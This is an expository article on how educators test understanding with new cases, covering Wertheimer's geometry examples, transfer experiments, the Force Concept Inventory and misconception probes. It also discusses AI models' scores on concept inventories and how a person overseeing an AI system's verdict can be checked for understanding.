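# Testing Understanding with New Cases: From Classroom Assessment to the Oversight of AI Verdicts

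## What does a question about a new case show that a repeated answer does not?

Testing understanding with new cases is a method from education research for finding out whether someone grasps an idea or only remembers what a teacher said about it. The tester asks about a situation that is new to the learner. A learner who has only memorised the taught answer has nothing to repeat, while one who understands why that answer was right can reason from that. Psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1900s, and science teachers later built standard tests on the same idea. People who study the oversight of artificial intelligence have recently become interested in the method, because an AI system can give someone a conclusion, along with reasons, in a field they have never studied.

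The best-known example is a geometry lesson. The first chapter of Max Wertheimer's *Productive Thinking* (1945) is about the area of the parallelogram, a four-sided figure whose opposite sides are parallel. Wertheimer was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive and grasp things as organised wholes.

A paper parallelogram leans to the right. Its horizontal sides are 10 cm long, its slanting sides are 5 cm long, and it is 4 cm high. A line straight down from the top left corner meets the bottom side 3 cm from the left and cuts off a right-angled triangle, 3 cm wide and 4 cm high. The gap under the overhang at the right-hand end has the same shape. Sliding the triangle 10 cm to the right fills this gap exactly, because the two slanting sides are equal and parallel, and makes a rectangle 10 cm by 4 cm. No paper has been added or removed, so the parallelogram has the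 same area as the rectangle, which is base times height, or 40 square centimetres. The psychologist Michael Wertheimer (1989), in *Verstehen lehren aus gestaltpsychologischer Sicht*, describes his father's example in the same way, with the triangle that juts out at one end making up for the triangle missing at the other.

*Learning and Transfer*, a chapter from the US National Academies, contrasts two ways of teaching pupils to find the area of a parallelogram. One group learned by rote to drop a perpendicular and apply a memorised formula. The other came to see that the parallelogram could be rearranged into a rectangle. Both groups did well on ordinary parallelograms, but only the second could find the areas of unfamiliar figures or tell which figures the method worked for. The rote group responded to the new figures by saying, "We haven't had that yet."

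Even turning the figure can cause trouble. If the same parallelogram stands on one of its 5 cm sides, its area is still 40, so its height is now 8 cm, and the long sides lean so far that the top sticks out 6 cm past the bottom. A pupil who follows the drill drops a line from the top left corner, but the line runs out through the side of the figure and lands a centimetre beyond the end of the base, so there is no triangle to move. A pupil who understands can turn the paper back, or may notice that the cut never had to start at a corner. Illustrative Mathematics, a publisher of school lessons, points out to teachers that the cut can go in different places as long as it is at a right angle to two opposite sides. A cut straight across the two long sides still makes pieces that slide together into a rectangle, whichever way those sides point.

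Adults get stuck here too. The trainee teachers in *Preservice Teachers' Understanding of the Area of a Parallelogram* hesitated over a parallelogram drawn inside a rectangle, which one called "unusual", and seemed less sure of their answers when they had no formula to rely on.

### The terms, from the same example

Recall means reproducing an answer, explanation or procedure in the form one learned it. Reciting "base times height" is recall, and so is reciting the story about the triangle. Transfer means using what one learned in one situation to deal with a different one. In near transfer, the new situation is much like the old one, such as the same figure rotated. In far transfer, it differs in subject, setting, time or form.

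Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, retells a problem from a later edition of his father's book. A painter is to gild the wall around a round church window one metre across. The gilding is bounded by two upright lines, each one metre long, that touch the window on the left and right, and by half-circles that join them at the top and bottom. The task is to find the gilded area. The two half-circles together are exactly the size of the window, so they fill the hole and leave a square of one metre by one metre. Someone who sees this does not have to work out the area of the four awkward corners. As in the parallelogram problem, the surplus in one place fills the shortage in another.

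A sum can work the same way. Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, describe another of Max Wertheimer's examples, the story that the young Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 10 almost at once. If 1 is paired with 10, 2 with 9 and so on, the larger number in each pair makes up for what the smaller one lacks. Each of the five pairs adds up to 11, so the total is 55. A pupil who applied the idea from paper shapes to this sum without a hint would show fairly far transfer.

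The three problems share a structure, which is the relation or principle that determines the answer. Their subjects (paper, a church, a row of numbers) are surface features. Wertheimer illustrates the difference with a toy bridge of wooden blocks. The top block must be at least as long as the gap between the uprights, and the uprights must be roughly equal in height, but the colour of the blocks makes no difference. A questioner can make a good new case by doing the equivalent of changing the colour and keeping the lengths, or of changing a length and asking whether the bridge still stands.

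Some learners have a misconception, which is worse than a gap in knowledge. It is a stable, widely held wrong idea that produces systematic wrong answers. For example, a pupil asked for the area of the parallelogram above may well multiply the two sides, 10 by 5, and answer 50. Eszter Herendiné-Kónya (2015) examined Hungarian pupils from grade 4 to grade 12 and found them wrongly extending the rectangle's area formula to other polygons. Multiplying the sides gives the right answer for every rectangle, so a teacher who sets only rectangles will never find this misconception. Max Wertheimer, according to his son, separated "good" errors, which fit the structure of the problem, from "bad" ones, which show blindness to it. A pupil who moves the triangle correctly and then slips in the multiplication has made a good error.

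The last term, validity, means how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. Suppose a pupil gets ten upright parallelograms right out of ten. The score is good evidence that the pupil can find the area of upright parallelograms, but poor evidence that the pupil knows why the method works, because a pupil taught by rote would have scored ten too. If five of the figures were turned and the pupil still got all ten right, the score would better support the second conclusion, but only if the teacher had not drilled turned figures the week before. Whether a case is new depends on what the pupil has already met, so nobody can tell from the question alone.

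### Two early experiments

Wertheimer's lesson illustrates the difference between the two kinds of learner well, but Öllinger and Goel, who admire the Gestalt psychologists' problems, find their theory and evidence at times vague and hard to formalise. Other experiments use a more structured design to test whether the two kinds of learner really differ.

In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will miss. One group heard an explanation of this bending, called refraction, while the other only practised. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, because all the boys had to learn to throw the dart and knowing the theory could not replace practice. Then the experimenters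 reduced the water to 4 inches. This made the target's apparent shift smaller, so the correction the boys had learned was now too large. The boys who knew the principle adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

Judd's result is lovely but thinly documented, since he reported neither the number of boys nor their scores. *Learning and Transfer* describes a repetition by Hendrickson and Schroeder in 1941. They used an air gun because darts bounced off the water, and counted the shots each of ninety eighth-grade boys needed before he could hit the target reliably. At a depth of six inches, boys without any explanation needed 9.1 shots on average, and boys with the fullest explanation needed 7.7. When the depth was changed to two inches, the figures were 6.0 and 4.6. The principle helped at the new depth, but it had also helped at the first, by about 1.4 shots each time. Boys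 who had heard no theory also improved when the depth changed. Knowing the principle seems to help on a new case, but the repetition did not reproduce Judd's finding that the two groups performed alike until the depth changed.

That picture did appear in an experiment with card tricks. George Katona, who worked closely with Max Wertheimer, had people learn to stack a small pack so that the cards would come out in a set order. In a trick of this type, the performer deals the top card face up, moves the next card to the bottom of the pack without showing it, deals the next, and so on until all eight cards are on the table. The colors should alternate, starting with red. The right stack, from the top, is red, red, black, red, red, black, black, black.

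Someone can memorise that row in a minute or so. They can also learn to work it out by drawing eight blanks, writing "red" in the first, skipping one, writing "black" in the next, and going round in this way, alternating colours and skipping one empty blank each time, until the row is full. The trick works either way. If the rule changes so that the performer moves two cards to the bottom each time instead of one, the stack has to be red, red, black, black, black, black, red, red. Someone who learned the method can find this new order by skipping two empty blanks each time instead of one, but it can't be worked out from the memorised row alone.

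Katona held that people who learn with understanding also remember better and for longer. In 1953 Ernest Hilgard and two colleagues repeated the card-trick work with high school students, some of whom memorised the solutions while others learned the reasoning. The next day both groups remembered what they had learned equally well, which doesn't support Katona's claim about memory, at least overnight. But the students who had learned the reasoning did better on new tricks. A teacher who tested only the original tricks would have concluded that the two lessons were equally good. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz conclude from the wider research that different ways of learning can look the same on a test of memory and quite different on a test of transfer.

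### What "understanding" means

So far "understanding" has meant whatever the second group had. Two philosophers have tried to say what that is.

Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017) describes understanding a topic as holding a connected body of information that rests on fact, is responsive to evidence, and enables non-trivial inference. An inference is trivial when it only restates its premises. The rote pupil knows only the formula "base times height" for parallelograms, unconnected to anything else. The other pupil knows how the facts connect: the sides are parallel, so the slants match, so the triangle fits the gap, so the area stays the same. If one of these facts changes, that pupil can work out what else changes.

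Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), asks the narrower question of what it takes to understand why one particular thing is so. On her account, someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason and identify the reason when given the conclusion, and they can do both in a case that is similar but not the same.

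*Learning and Transfer* has an example that illustrates the list. Students can learn that arteries are thicker and more elastic than veins, and that this is because blood leaves the heart in surges, so the artery wall has to stretch and spring back. A student with a good memory could then state both the fact and the reason, and get from either one to the other. Rewording them is harder to do from memory, though a fluent student can manage a fair amount of it. But if a teacher asks whether an artificial artery would have to be elastic, the student has no sentence from the lesson to repeat, and has to work out what the elasticity was for and whether something else could do that job.

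Both accounts therefore lead to new cases. On a familiar case, someone who reasons and someone who remembers can give the same answer, so a listener cannot tell which they did. Elgin's non-trivial inference and the last items on Hills's list both concern what a person can do beyond what they were given, so the direct way to look for understanding is to ask for something they were not given. The answer is still only evidence, because people can guess correctly and those who understand can make mistakes. The feeling of having understood is not part of either account. A pupil may feel quite sure of "base times height" until they see the figure turned.

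Now suppose that the explanation comes from an AI system. A planning official with no training in engineering has to decide whether a small dam may go ahead. The system reports that the design is safe and gives four reasons in clear prose. Call this a verdict, meaning a conclusion that an AI system has prepared, with its reasons, for a person to accept or reject. The official is the overseer, the person who must accept or reject the verdict and who answers for the decision. The official reads the reasons, finds them sensible, repeats them accurately to the council and signs. From this the council cannot tell whether the official understands the reasons, like the pupils who could move the triangle, or can only repeat them, like the pupils who had the formula. The pupils at least had a teacher who knew geometry. People disagree about whether an overseer needs to understand a verdict or whether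 a good record on the system's part is enough. A council that does want to know whether the official understands would learn little from hearing the four reasons again. It could ask the official whether the verdict would still hold if the ground under the dam were sand instead of clay, and why.

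## How does a concept inventory tell a grasped concept from a memorised answer?

Hestenes (1998), in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, reports that in a typical university physics course nearly 80% of the students could state Newton's third law at the start, and fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. Under this law, when one thing pushes on another, the other pushes back just as hard. Most students had evidently learned to state the law at school. The second figure comes from a test that required them to apply it to colliding vehicles and to two people shoving each other apart in office chairs.

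A concept inventory is a standard multiple-choice test of a few basic concepts. David Hestenes, a physicist at Arizona State University, wrote one called the Force Concept Inventory with two high-school teachers. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) printed the whole test for other teachers to copy. Each question, or item, has five options, and nearly all the wrong ones are distractors, written to attract people who hold a particular misconception. The original had 29 items. The 1995 revision, now the usual version, has 30 items and takes about half an hour, according to PhysPort, a website of resources for physics teachers.

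The items require no calculation. They are worded in everyday English because Hestenes had noticed that students often respond to the form of technical language instead of its meaning. Physics professors tend to think the items are too trivial to be worth asking until they see how poorly their own students do on them.

### The truck and the car

In one item a large truck and a small car collide head-on, and the student has to compare the forces they exert on each other.

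| Option, in brief | Idea behind it |
|---|---|
| The truck pushes harder on the car | The heavier thing exerts the greater force |
| The car pushes harder on the truck | No common misconception, and few students choose it |
| Neither pushes on the other; the car just got in the way | Obstacles exert no force |
| The truck pushes on the car, which does not push back | The heavier thing exerts the greater force, taken to the limit |
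| Each pushes equally hard on the other | Newton's third law |

The last option is right. The car fares worse because it is lighter. If the truck weighs ten times as much, the same force changes the car's speed ten times as fast as the truck's. A student who can recite the third law has the sentence needed to answer, but must also see that it applies to a crash and trust it over the mental picture of a flattened car.

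In ordinary Arizona high-school classes, most students chose the first option, which is wrong, both before the physics course (73%) and after it (66%). Right answers rose from 21% to 33%. Among Swackhamer's own students, who did laboratory work and a great deal of discussion, the share choosing the first option fell from 84% to 6%. At Harvard, 26% still chose it after a conventional course. Hestenes and colleagues attribute this choice to what they call the dominance principle, the belief that in any struggle the bigger or more active party exerts more force. They interviewed 16 first-year physics graduate students and found three who still reasoned this way about a car pushing a truck.

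A concept inventory distinguishes understanding from memorisation largely through its distractors, the wrong options. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, someone who half remembers the lesson can often eliminate the silly options. The inventory's distractors are harder to eliminate because they are what people actually believe. A student who consistently follows common sense can score below the 20% expected from blind guessing.

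The inventory also tests the same idea in more than one situation. In one item, someone drops two metal balls from a roof, one twice as heavy as the other, and the student says which lands first. In another, two such balls roll off a table at the same speed, and the student says which lands farther out. Both answers depend on the fact that the heavier ball takes no less time to fall. After the course, 75% of the ordinary Arizona students answered the roof question correctly, but only 35% answered the table question correctly. Hestenes and colleagues remark that the roof question is no doubt closer to what teachers discuss in class. The table question is also somewhat harder, since the balls move sideways as well as down, so memory can't account for the whole gap. Still, a teacher who had asked only the roof question would have thought that three quarters of the class understood the idea.

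### Making an inventory

The inventory grew out of an earlier test, the Mechanics Diagnostic, which Hestenes developed with Ibrahim Halloun. According to *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a chapter of a dissertation on physics teaching, they developed it over three years, giving successive versions to more than 1,000 college students.

The first step was to choose the concepts. For the later inventory, Hestenes and colleagues split the idea of force into six parts: describing motion, Newton's three laws, how forces combine, and the kinds of force there are. To find out what students thought instead, Halloun and Hestenes had them answer early versions in their own words, then used the most common wrong answers as options in later versions. An expert working alone would be unlikely to invent some of these. A few students believe, for example, that a ball moving in a circle will keep curving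 after it is released because it has been "trained" to.

The makers then pilot the draft with a group of students and compute two numbers for each item. Difficulty is the share of students who get the item right, so a high figure means an easy item. Discrimination is how well the item separates students who do well on the whole test from those who do badly. A simple measure of it is the share of right answers among the top quarter of scorers minus the share among the bottom quarter. If 90% of the top group and 30% of the bottom group get an item right, its discrimination is 0.6. If the figures are 90% and 80%, it is 0.1, and the item barely separates the two groups.

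Item 19 in the 1992 version, on how two forces combine, was one of these weak items because a student could choose the right answer by assuming that the stronger force wins. About 65% of the ordinary Arizona students got it right before any teaching. In Wells's own class, the share of right answers fell from 81% to 76%, even though scores on other items rose sharply. The 1995 revision dropped the item, and average scores went down slightly.

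Experts have to review the items too. Physics professors and graduate students criticised early drafts of the Mechanics Diagnostic, and graduate students took the test to check that they agreed on the correct answers. The test's developers interviewed beginners to see whether they understood the questions as intended, and searched the papers of 31 students with A grades for signs of a common misreading. For the inventory itself, Hestenes and colleagues discarded two problems they liked because students misread them more often than not, usually by overlooking a preposition.

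About half of the finished inventory came from the older test. A more recent example is the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which covers how motion looks from a moving boat or a falling lift. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was developed at the University of Trento through interviews, expert review, pilots and statistical checks. The inventory has 21 items, and 267 first-year physics students took it over several years. They averaged 62%, but only about 31% could say how a pendulum moves when its apparatus is in free fall. Other inventories cover electricity and magnetism, graphs of motion, optics and quantum mechanics.

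### What a course adds

Teachers usually give an inventory twice, before and after a course. The raw difference is awkward to compare between classes, since a class that starts at 80% has little room to improve. So researchers use the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the class actually made:

g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

A class that goes from 45% to 70% has gained 25 of a possible 55 points, so its g is 25/55, or 0.45. A class that goes from 80% to 89% has gained only 9 of a possible 20 points, but its g is also 0.45.

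Hake's *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998) collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. In 14 of them, teachers relied on lectures, recipe-like laboratory work and standard problems. In the other 48, students spent much of their time on activities and discussion that gave them immediate feedback. The average gain was 0.23 in the traditional courses (standard deviation 0.04) and 0.48 in the interactive ones (standard deviation 0.14). No course reached 0.7. The gain had almost no correlation (0.02) with a class's starting score, which is desirable in a measure of teaching.

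Hake had asked for data at conferences and on mailing lists, and teachers with good results are more likely to send them in. He acknowledges this, but argues that the survey can still show whether interactive teaching *can* beat lecturing, though not by how much it does on average. The later survey by Von Korff and colleagues (2016), *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics*, is a better guide to the average. PhysPort gives its figures for 31,000 college students in 450 classes as 0.39 for interactive teaching and 0.22 for traditional lectures. The figure for lectures is almost the same as in Hake's survey, but the advantage of interactive teaching is about a third smaller. These results come from published papers, so they may also overstate the benefit of interactive teaching.

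The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur thought that students who score badly on such a test would still do well on real physics problems. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls reading in 1990 about students who believed that the truck hits harder, and thinking "Not my students…!" So he gave his class the Mechanics Diagnostic. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things".

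The results were poor enough that Mazur tried an experiment on a midterm exam in the spring of 1991. The first problem was a simple question, without numbers, about closing a switch in an electric circuit. The last was a conventional problem on the same physics, in which students had to set up and solve two equations. Although most physicists would call the first problem easier, 39% of the students did substantially worse on it than on the last, while only 9% did substantially better. Some scored zero on the first and full marks on the last. Over 40% mistakenly thought that closing the switch would leave the current from the battery unchanged. They had learned a procedure for the equations, which was enough to solve the conventional problem.

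This was one class and one pair of problems, though Mazur saw the same pattern in many other pairs that semester. A much larger group had similar trouble with a circuit question described on the website *Lillian C. McDermott*, which covers that physics education researcher's work. Students had to rank identical bulbs by brightness. About 15% of more than 1,000 students in university physics courses got it right, whether they answered before or after the standard lectures. Among about 100 teaching assistants and postdoctoral researchers in physics, 70% got it right.

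Mazur lectured less and spent about a third of each class period on short conceptual questions, which students answered alone and then argued over with their neighbours. The class's gain on the Force Concept Inventory doubled. When Mazur reused the 1985 final exam in 1991, his students also did better on the conventional problems than the 1985 class had.

### Does it measure one concept?

If the inventory measures a single concept of force, students who get one item right should tend to get the others right too. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller checked this using data from the University of Minnesota and a suburban high school. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that the same people tend to get right or wrong together. Of the six parts of the force concept, only the third law showed up as a group of its own, along with a piece of one other. The other items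 were only loosely related, and they warned teachers against concluding that the test measures students' understanding of a "force concept".

Hestenes and Halloun (1995), in *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, replied that most of these students did not have the concept, so their answers had no reason to cluster. The six parts describe physics and were never meant to describe how students think. They added that if physics professors took the test, every item would correlate almost perfectly with every other. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because professors would get nearly every item right, and both correlation and factor analysis need answers that differ from person to person.

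But the two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *The search for conceptual coherence in FCI data*, Halloun and Hestenes note that Huffman and Heller accept the inventory as a test of the Newtonian concept. It remains unclear how to interpret a middling score. Hestenes and Halloun treat 85% as the threshold for mastery of the concept and 60% as the point where students are just beginning to use it coherently. A score of 50% probably reflects fragments of knowledge that students recall in some situations and not in others, rather than half a concept.

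Two neighbouring items from the 1992 test show how students can answer correctly without grasping the concept. In both, a small car pushes a broken-down truck. The car is still speeding up in the first item and has reached a steady speed in the second. By Newton's third law, the car and truck push on each other equally hard in both cases. After the course, 64% of the ordinary Arizona students answered correctly for the steady speed, but 19% did for the speeding up. Many of the 64% can't have been using the third law, since it applies equally during acceleration. They may have been thinking that steady motion means balanced forces, which is true of the forces on one object but doesn't apply to the forces between two. Hestenes and colleagues found in interviews that right answers for wrong reasons, or false passes, were fairly common, so they advise treating any score below about 80% as an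 upper limit on what the student understands.

*Multiple Choice Concept Tests* also describes a small study by Steinberg and Sabella, who compared students' answers on the inventory with their answers to similar exam problems a week later. On the inventory, 54% correctly compared the forces on a lift moving at constant speed. On the exam, 90% did so for a steel ball on a moving platform. Mazur saw the reverse problem, in which students did well on exam-style questions without understanding the physics. Here the students may well have known the physics but not thought to use it on the inventory, because the lift question seemed more like everyday conversation than the exam problem did. Mazur's student similarly had one set of answers for the professor and another for private use.

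Researchers still fit factor models to the test, and PhysPort lists several studies on whether it is fair to women and to different racial groups. Men score about 10% higher on average, but this gap alone doesn't show that the items are biased, because the groups may differ in what they have been taught. Researchers usually check for bias by comparing men and women with the same total score. If the men still do better on one item, something besides the physics may be helping them, perhaps the item's setting. The inventory often uses cannonballs and hockey pucks, and one variant keeps the physics and the answer key but moves the questions into more everyday scenes.

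### When the answers get out

All of this depends on students not having seen the items before. Hestenes and colleagues warn that students can memorise inventory answers "as well as anything else". The items are meant to make students reason, and a student who already has the answer can skip the reasoning. Even honest use can spoil an item. A teacher who discusses the truck and the car in class, which is a good way to teach the third law, can no longer use that item to find out who understands the law.

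Hestenes later wrote that teaching to the test "fails badly", because answers learned by rote have a half-life of a few days. This is consistent with the earlier warning, because a leaked item does the most harm when the test comes soon after the leak. If the half-life were three days, a class drilled on the answers would do very well the next morning but would have forgotten about 96% of them two weeks later.

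Students' results can sometimes reveal that a test has leaked. Hestenes and colleagues suggest looking for items on which all the students choose the same wrong answer, since students reasoning for themselves would choose different ones. Hake looked for students whose inventory scores did not match their other grades, found none at Indiana University, and dropped the data from the one course with a reported leak. But most of Hake's evidence that teachers did not teach to the test comes from teachers who said so on a questionnaire. Hake proposed stricter security for the future, with tests kept as confidential as a medical school entrance exam and items drawn from a pool so that even the teacher doesn't know which ones will come up.

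### AI models take the test

The items and answer keys of the old concept inventories have been online for years, so an AI model with a high score may understand the physics or may have memorised the answers, and we can't tell which from the score alone. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (2025) gives average scores for a range of models on four inventories, from 35% on one in optics to 65% on one in electricity and magnetism, with more than 50 points between the best and worst models. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) describes a plan to have a model translate the test and answer it before and after translation, to check that the physics is unchanged. A model that had memorised the answer key might pass this check even if its translation was bad.

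Tufino and colleagues avoided the problem by using the Trento inventory before it appeared online. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they showed three models a picture of each item 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for students. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on raised its score to about 85%. The physics was textbook material, but the questions were new, so memory of the answer key cannot explain these scores.

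The models made different mistakes from the students. In one item, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat passes along it, and the question is how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. About 84% of students answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 30 times because it misread the drawing and then applied correct physics to the wrong picture. Only a few students chose that option. Distractors drawn from students' misconceptions are therefore a poor guide to what an AI model has got wrong. However, a class that had copied from GPT-5.2 would have shown the pattern that Hestenes and colleagues associate with a leak.

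Tufino and colleagues conclude that teachers can no longer rely on inventories taken at home and should give them in person, under supervision. Response times suggest that students do use AI when unsupervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students took on an online maths test before and after the release of ChatGPT. In unsupervised tests, times on word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, fell by 11.6% relative to problems based on graphs. In supervised tests they did not change. Shorter times are indirect evidence, but it is hard to explain otherwise why students became quicker at word problems only when unsupervised.

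*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) treats this as a problem of validity more than of cheating, and cites an earlier warning by Dawson that the least secure tasks are reusable, unsupervised ones with a single right answer. A concept inventory taken at home has all three features. Writing new items doesn't help much there, since the models did well on new items too. The same problem would arise if the planning official with the dam answered the question about sand and clay with the AI system open on the desk. The council may get an excellent answer without knowing whether it came from the official or the AI.

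## How do misconception probes find a wrong idea behind a right answer?

Most students can predict that a coin tossed straight up will slow down, stop and fall back. Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues describe an experiment in which the science education researcher John Clement asked university students taking mechanics to draw the forces on the coin while it was on its way up. Apart from slight air resistance, the only force on the coin at that point is gravity, which points down. But students often drew an arrow pointing up, and some explained it as the "force from your hand". They seem to have thought that the throw puts a force into the coin, and that the coin turns back once this force has run down. Students with this idea can still predict the coin's path well enough, so a question about the path would never expose it.

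A concept inventory can also miss a misconception, since its distractors reveal one only when it leads to a wrong answer. Misconception probes are questions and tasks that also bring out the reason behind an answer. The longest take an hour or two with each person, and the shortest add a line or two to a printed test.

### Asking for the reason

In a clinical interview, the interviewer sets a problem, has the person think aloud, and follows up on what they say. Psychologists have used this method at least since Jean Piaget's studies of children, though they have codified it much less than their quantitative methods, as diSessa (2007) points out in *An interactional analysis of clinical interviewing*.

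Hull, Yasuda and Mae (2024), in *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory*, quote from ten interviews with Japanese university students who had taken the inventory. On an item about a rocket in outer space whose engine has just shut off, one student correctly chose the straight path but explained that even with the engine off "the force going forward is always acting in the same direction". This is the same mistake as with the coin, since no force is acting on the rocket and it keeps going because nothing stops it. Another student admitted to having no idea what outer space would be like but still got a rocket item right, explaining, "Somehow, I just think this is the answer."

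The ten students gave 26 right answers on the four rocket items, and the researchers judged three of those answers to be false passes. They judged one of the 14 wrong answers to be a false fail, meaning a wrong answer from a student who does understand. That student had missed a small difference between two drawings.

These judgements depend on the interviewer. One student talked of adding the rocket's sideways motion to the upward force of the engine. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because a speed can't be added to a force, but the student may have meant the upward speed that the force produces. Hull and colleagues went only by what students had said and counted it as a false pass, but someone else might have given the student the benefit of the doubt.

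A predict-observe-explain task takes less time, because a whole class can do it at once. Pupils say what they think will happen and why, watch it happen, and then explain any difference. For example, a teacher might ask whether a thermometer wrapped in a winter coat overnight will show a higher temperature than one left on the table. It won't, because a coat only slows heat loss and a thermometer produces no heat. A pupil who predicted a higher reading may now say that cold air must have got in, which shows the teacher how firmly the pupil believes that coats make heat. Another pupil may have the same misconception but correctly predict no difference, because they think this coat is too thin to warm the thermometer.

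Someone still has to read all those explanations. A two-tier item avoids this by giving a list of possible reasons to choose from after the answer, so that a machine can mark both. David Treagust, an Australian science educator, developed tests of this kind in the 1980s. Take the Force Concept Inventory's item about the car pushing the truck at a steady speed. The first tier asks how the forces between them compare, and the second might offer these reasons among others:

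- the speed is steady, so the forces must balance
- two things always push equally hard on each other

Both reasons fit the right answer, but only the second is Newton's third law. The extra tier also makes a lucky guess less likely. With five answers and five reasons, a student guessing blindly gets both right one time in 25, compared with one in five for the answer alone.

A list of reasons can leave out the one a student has. *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory* (Rebello and Zollman, 2004) compared four of the inventory's multiple-choice items with open-ended versions. About the same share of students got each version right, but a significant percentage of the open-ended answers matched none of the printed options. The list also has to include the right reason, and a student may recognise it from class even if they would never have thought of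 it themselves.

### Adding confidence

A wrong answer with a wrong reason may come from a misconception, but it may also come from a student who had no idea and ticked two boxes. A three-tier item therefore also asks how sure the student is. The usual way to read the results is roughly this:

| Answer | Reason | Sure? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Understanding |
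| Right | Wrong | Yes | A misconception that happens to give the right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | A misconception |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | A slip or a misreading |
| Right | Either | No | A guess, or shaky knowledge |
| Wrong | Either | No | A gap in knowledge |

In a four-tier item, students rate their confidence twice, once in their answer and once in their reason. The two ratings help identify recall. A student who is certain that the forces are equal but unsure why has probably memorised the answer.

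Brain researchers have sorted answers in a similar way. *Linking neuroscientific research on decision making to the educational context*, a study of beginners answering questions about electric circuits, distinguishes "legitimate certainty", where the student is right and sure of it, from over-estimation. Any such scheme can misclassify students because people differ in how readily they call themselves sure. A timid student with a misconception can look like one with a gap in knowledge. To establish a misconception, the tester needs to see the same student repeat a confident mistake and other students share it.

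### How many right answers are false passes?

Ten interviews can show that false passes happen, but not how common they are. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, estimated how common they are by writing subquestions for four items, each about one idea needed for the full answer. In one item, someone swings a steel ball in a circle on a string, the string breaks, and the student chooses the ball's path. The right choice is a straight line in the direction the ball was moving when the string broke. Some students in the interviews had chosen it because they thought a force was pushing the ball that way. So one subquestion asks for the direction of the horizontal force on the ball just after the string breaks (there is none), and the other asks for the direction of its velocity. A student who chose the right path but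 missed either subquestion counted as a false pass.

The researchers had usable answers from 1,110 students starting physics courses at four middle-ranking Japanese universities. They compared students with the same total score, because strong students make few false passes and weak students have few right answers.

Yasuda and Taniguchi (2017), in *Validating the Force Concept Inventory with Sub-Questions*, had used subquestions on the same four items in a 2013 survey of 524 students, but calculated a different figure. They counted how many of the students who missed a subquestion still got the original item right, separately for those who had studied the topic and those who had not.

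| Item | Yasuda and colleagues: false passes among all students scoring 15 out of 30 | Yasuda and Taniguchi: right answers among those who missed a subquestion, topic not studied | The same, topic studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces on a ball in a curved channel | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Path of a ball leaving the channel | 57% | 58% | 65% |
| Path of a ball when its string breaks | 62% | 35% | 61% |
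| Car pushing a truck at a steady speed | 55% | 13% | 52% |

Among students who missed a subquestion about the car and the truck, 52% of those who had studied the third law still got the item right, compared with only 13% of those who had never studied it. Lessons on the law had apparently given students a way to reach the right answer without understanding it, perhaps the rule about balanced forces or the memory of a similar question. The item about the forces on the ball in the channel had few false passes by comparison. Most of them were probably guesses, since the interviewers had not found anyone reaching that answer by bad reasoning.

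For a student who scored 15, the four rates add up to 1.85 marks, or about 12% of the score. The true figure for the whole test must be higher, because nobody had checked the other 26 items. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues used data from 500 students to estimate the rest from the item about forces in the channel, and concluded that a true score can be less than half the raw score. Because that conclusion relies so heavily on one item, it is less secure than the estimate of about 10% from the four items alone. According to KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, the team found the 10% figure again with 2,226 responses from 16 universities in Japan and the United States.

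Subquestions can also give wrong results. One subquestion about the car and the truck asks which force balances the car's push on the truck. A student could know the third law and still miss this, so some of the 55% may not be false passes. Other students get the subquestions right by luck or bad reasoning. Yasuda and colleagues expect this second error to be more common and therefore consider their estimate cautious, but they did not measure it.

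They also did not measure false fails on the original items. Hull and colleagues describe how one could arise on an item about a ball falling from a moving aeroplane. Students who imagine themselves on board will say it drops straight down. This is right for a passenger, but the item asks what someone on the ground would see.

### One wrong theory or many loose ideas?

Researchers disagree about whether a misconception that a student reveals on one item will reappear on the next, because they disagree about what a misconception is.

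Michael McCloskey thought that many people hold a definite, mistaken theory of motion. In the version diSessa (2004) quotes, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it going and gradually fades. The coin and rocket examples both fit this theory. Stella Vosniadou also treats everyday ideas as a connected system, based on fundamental assumptions about what kinds of things exist and how they affect one another. Michelene Chi describes the mistake as putting a concept in the wrong category, such as thinking of heat as a substance instead of a process.

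Andrea diSessa argues that untaught knowledge is more fragmented. People have many small intuitions from experience, and different situations call up different ones. The two views explain a common mistake about the seasons differently. Many people say that summer is warm because the Earth is closest to the Sun then. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* (Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues, 2021) traces this idea partly to experience with stoves and campfires. If McCloskey's kind of account is right here, these people have a faulty model of the Earth's orbit. If diSessa's is right, they may never have thought about the orbit until someone asked, and the question reminded them of campfires. If they were asked why Australia has winter in July, they may think of something else.

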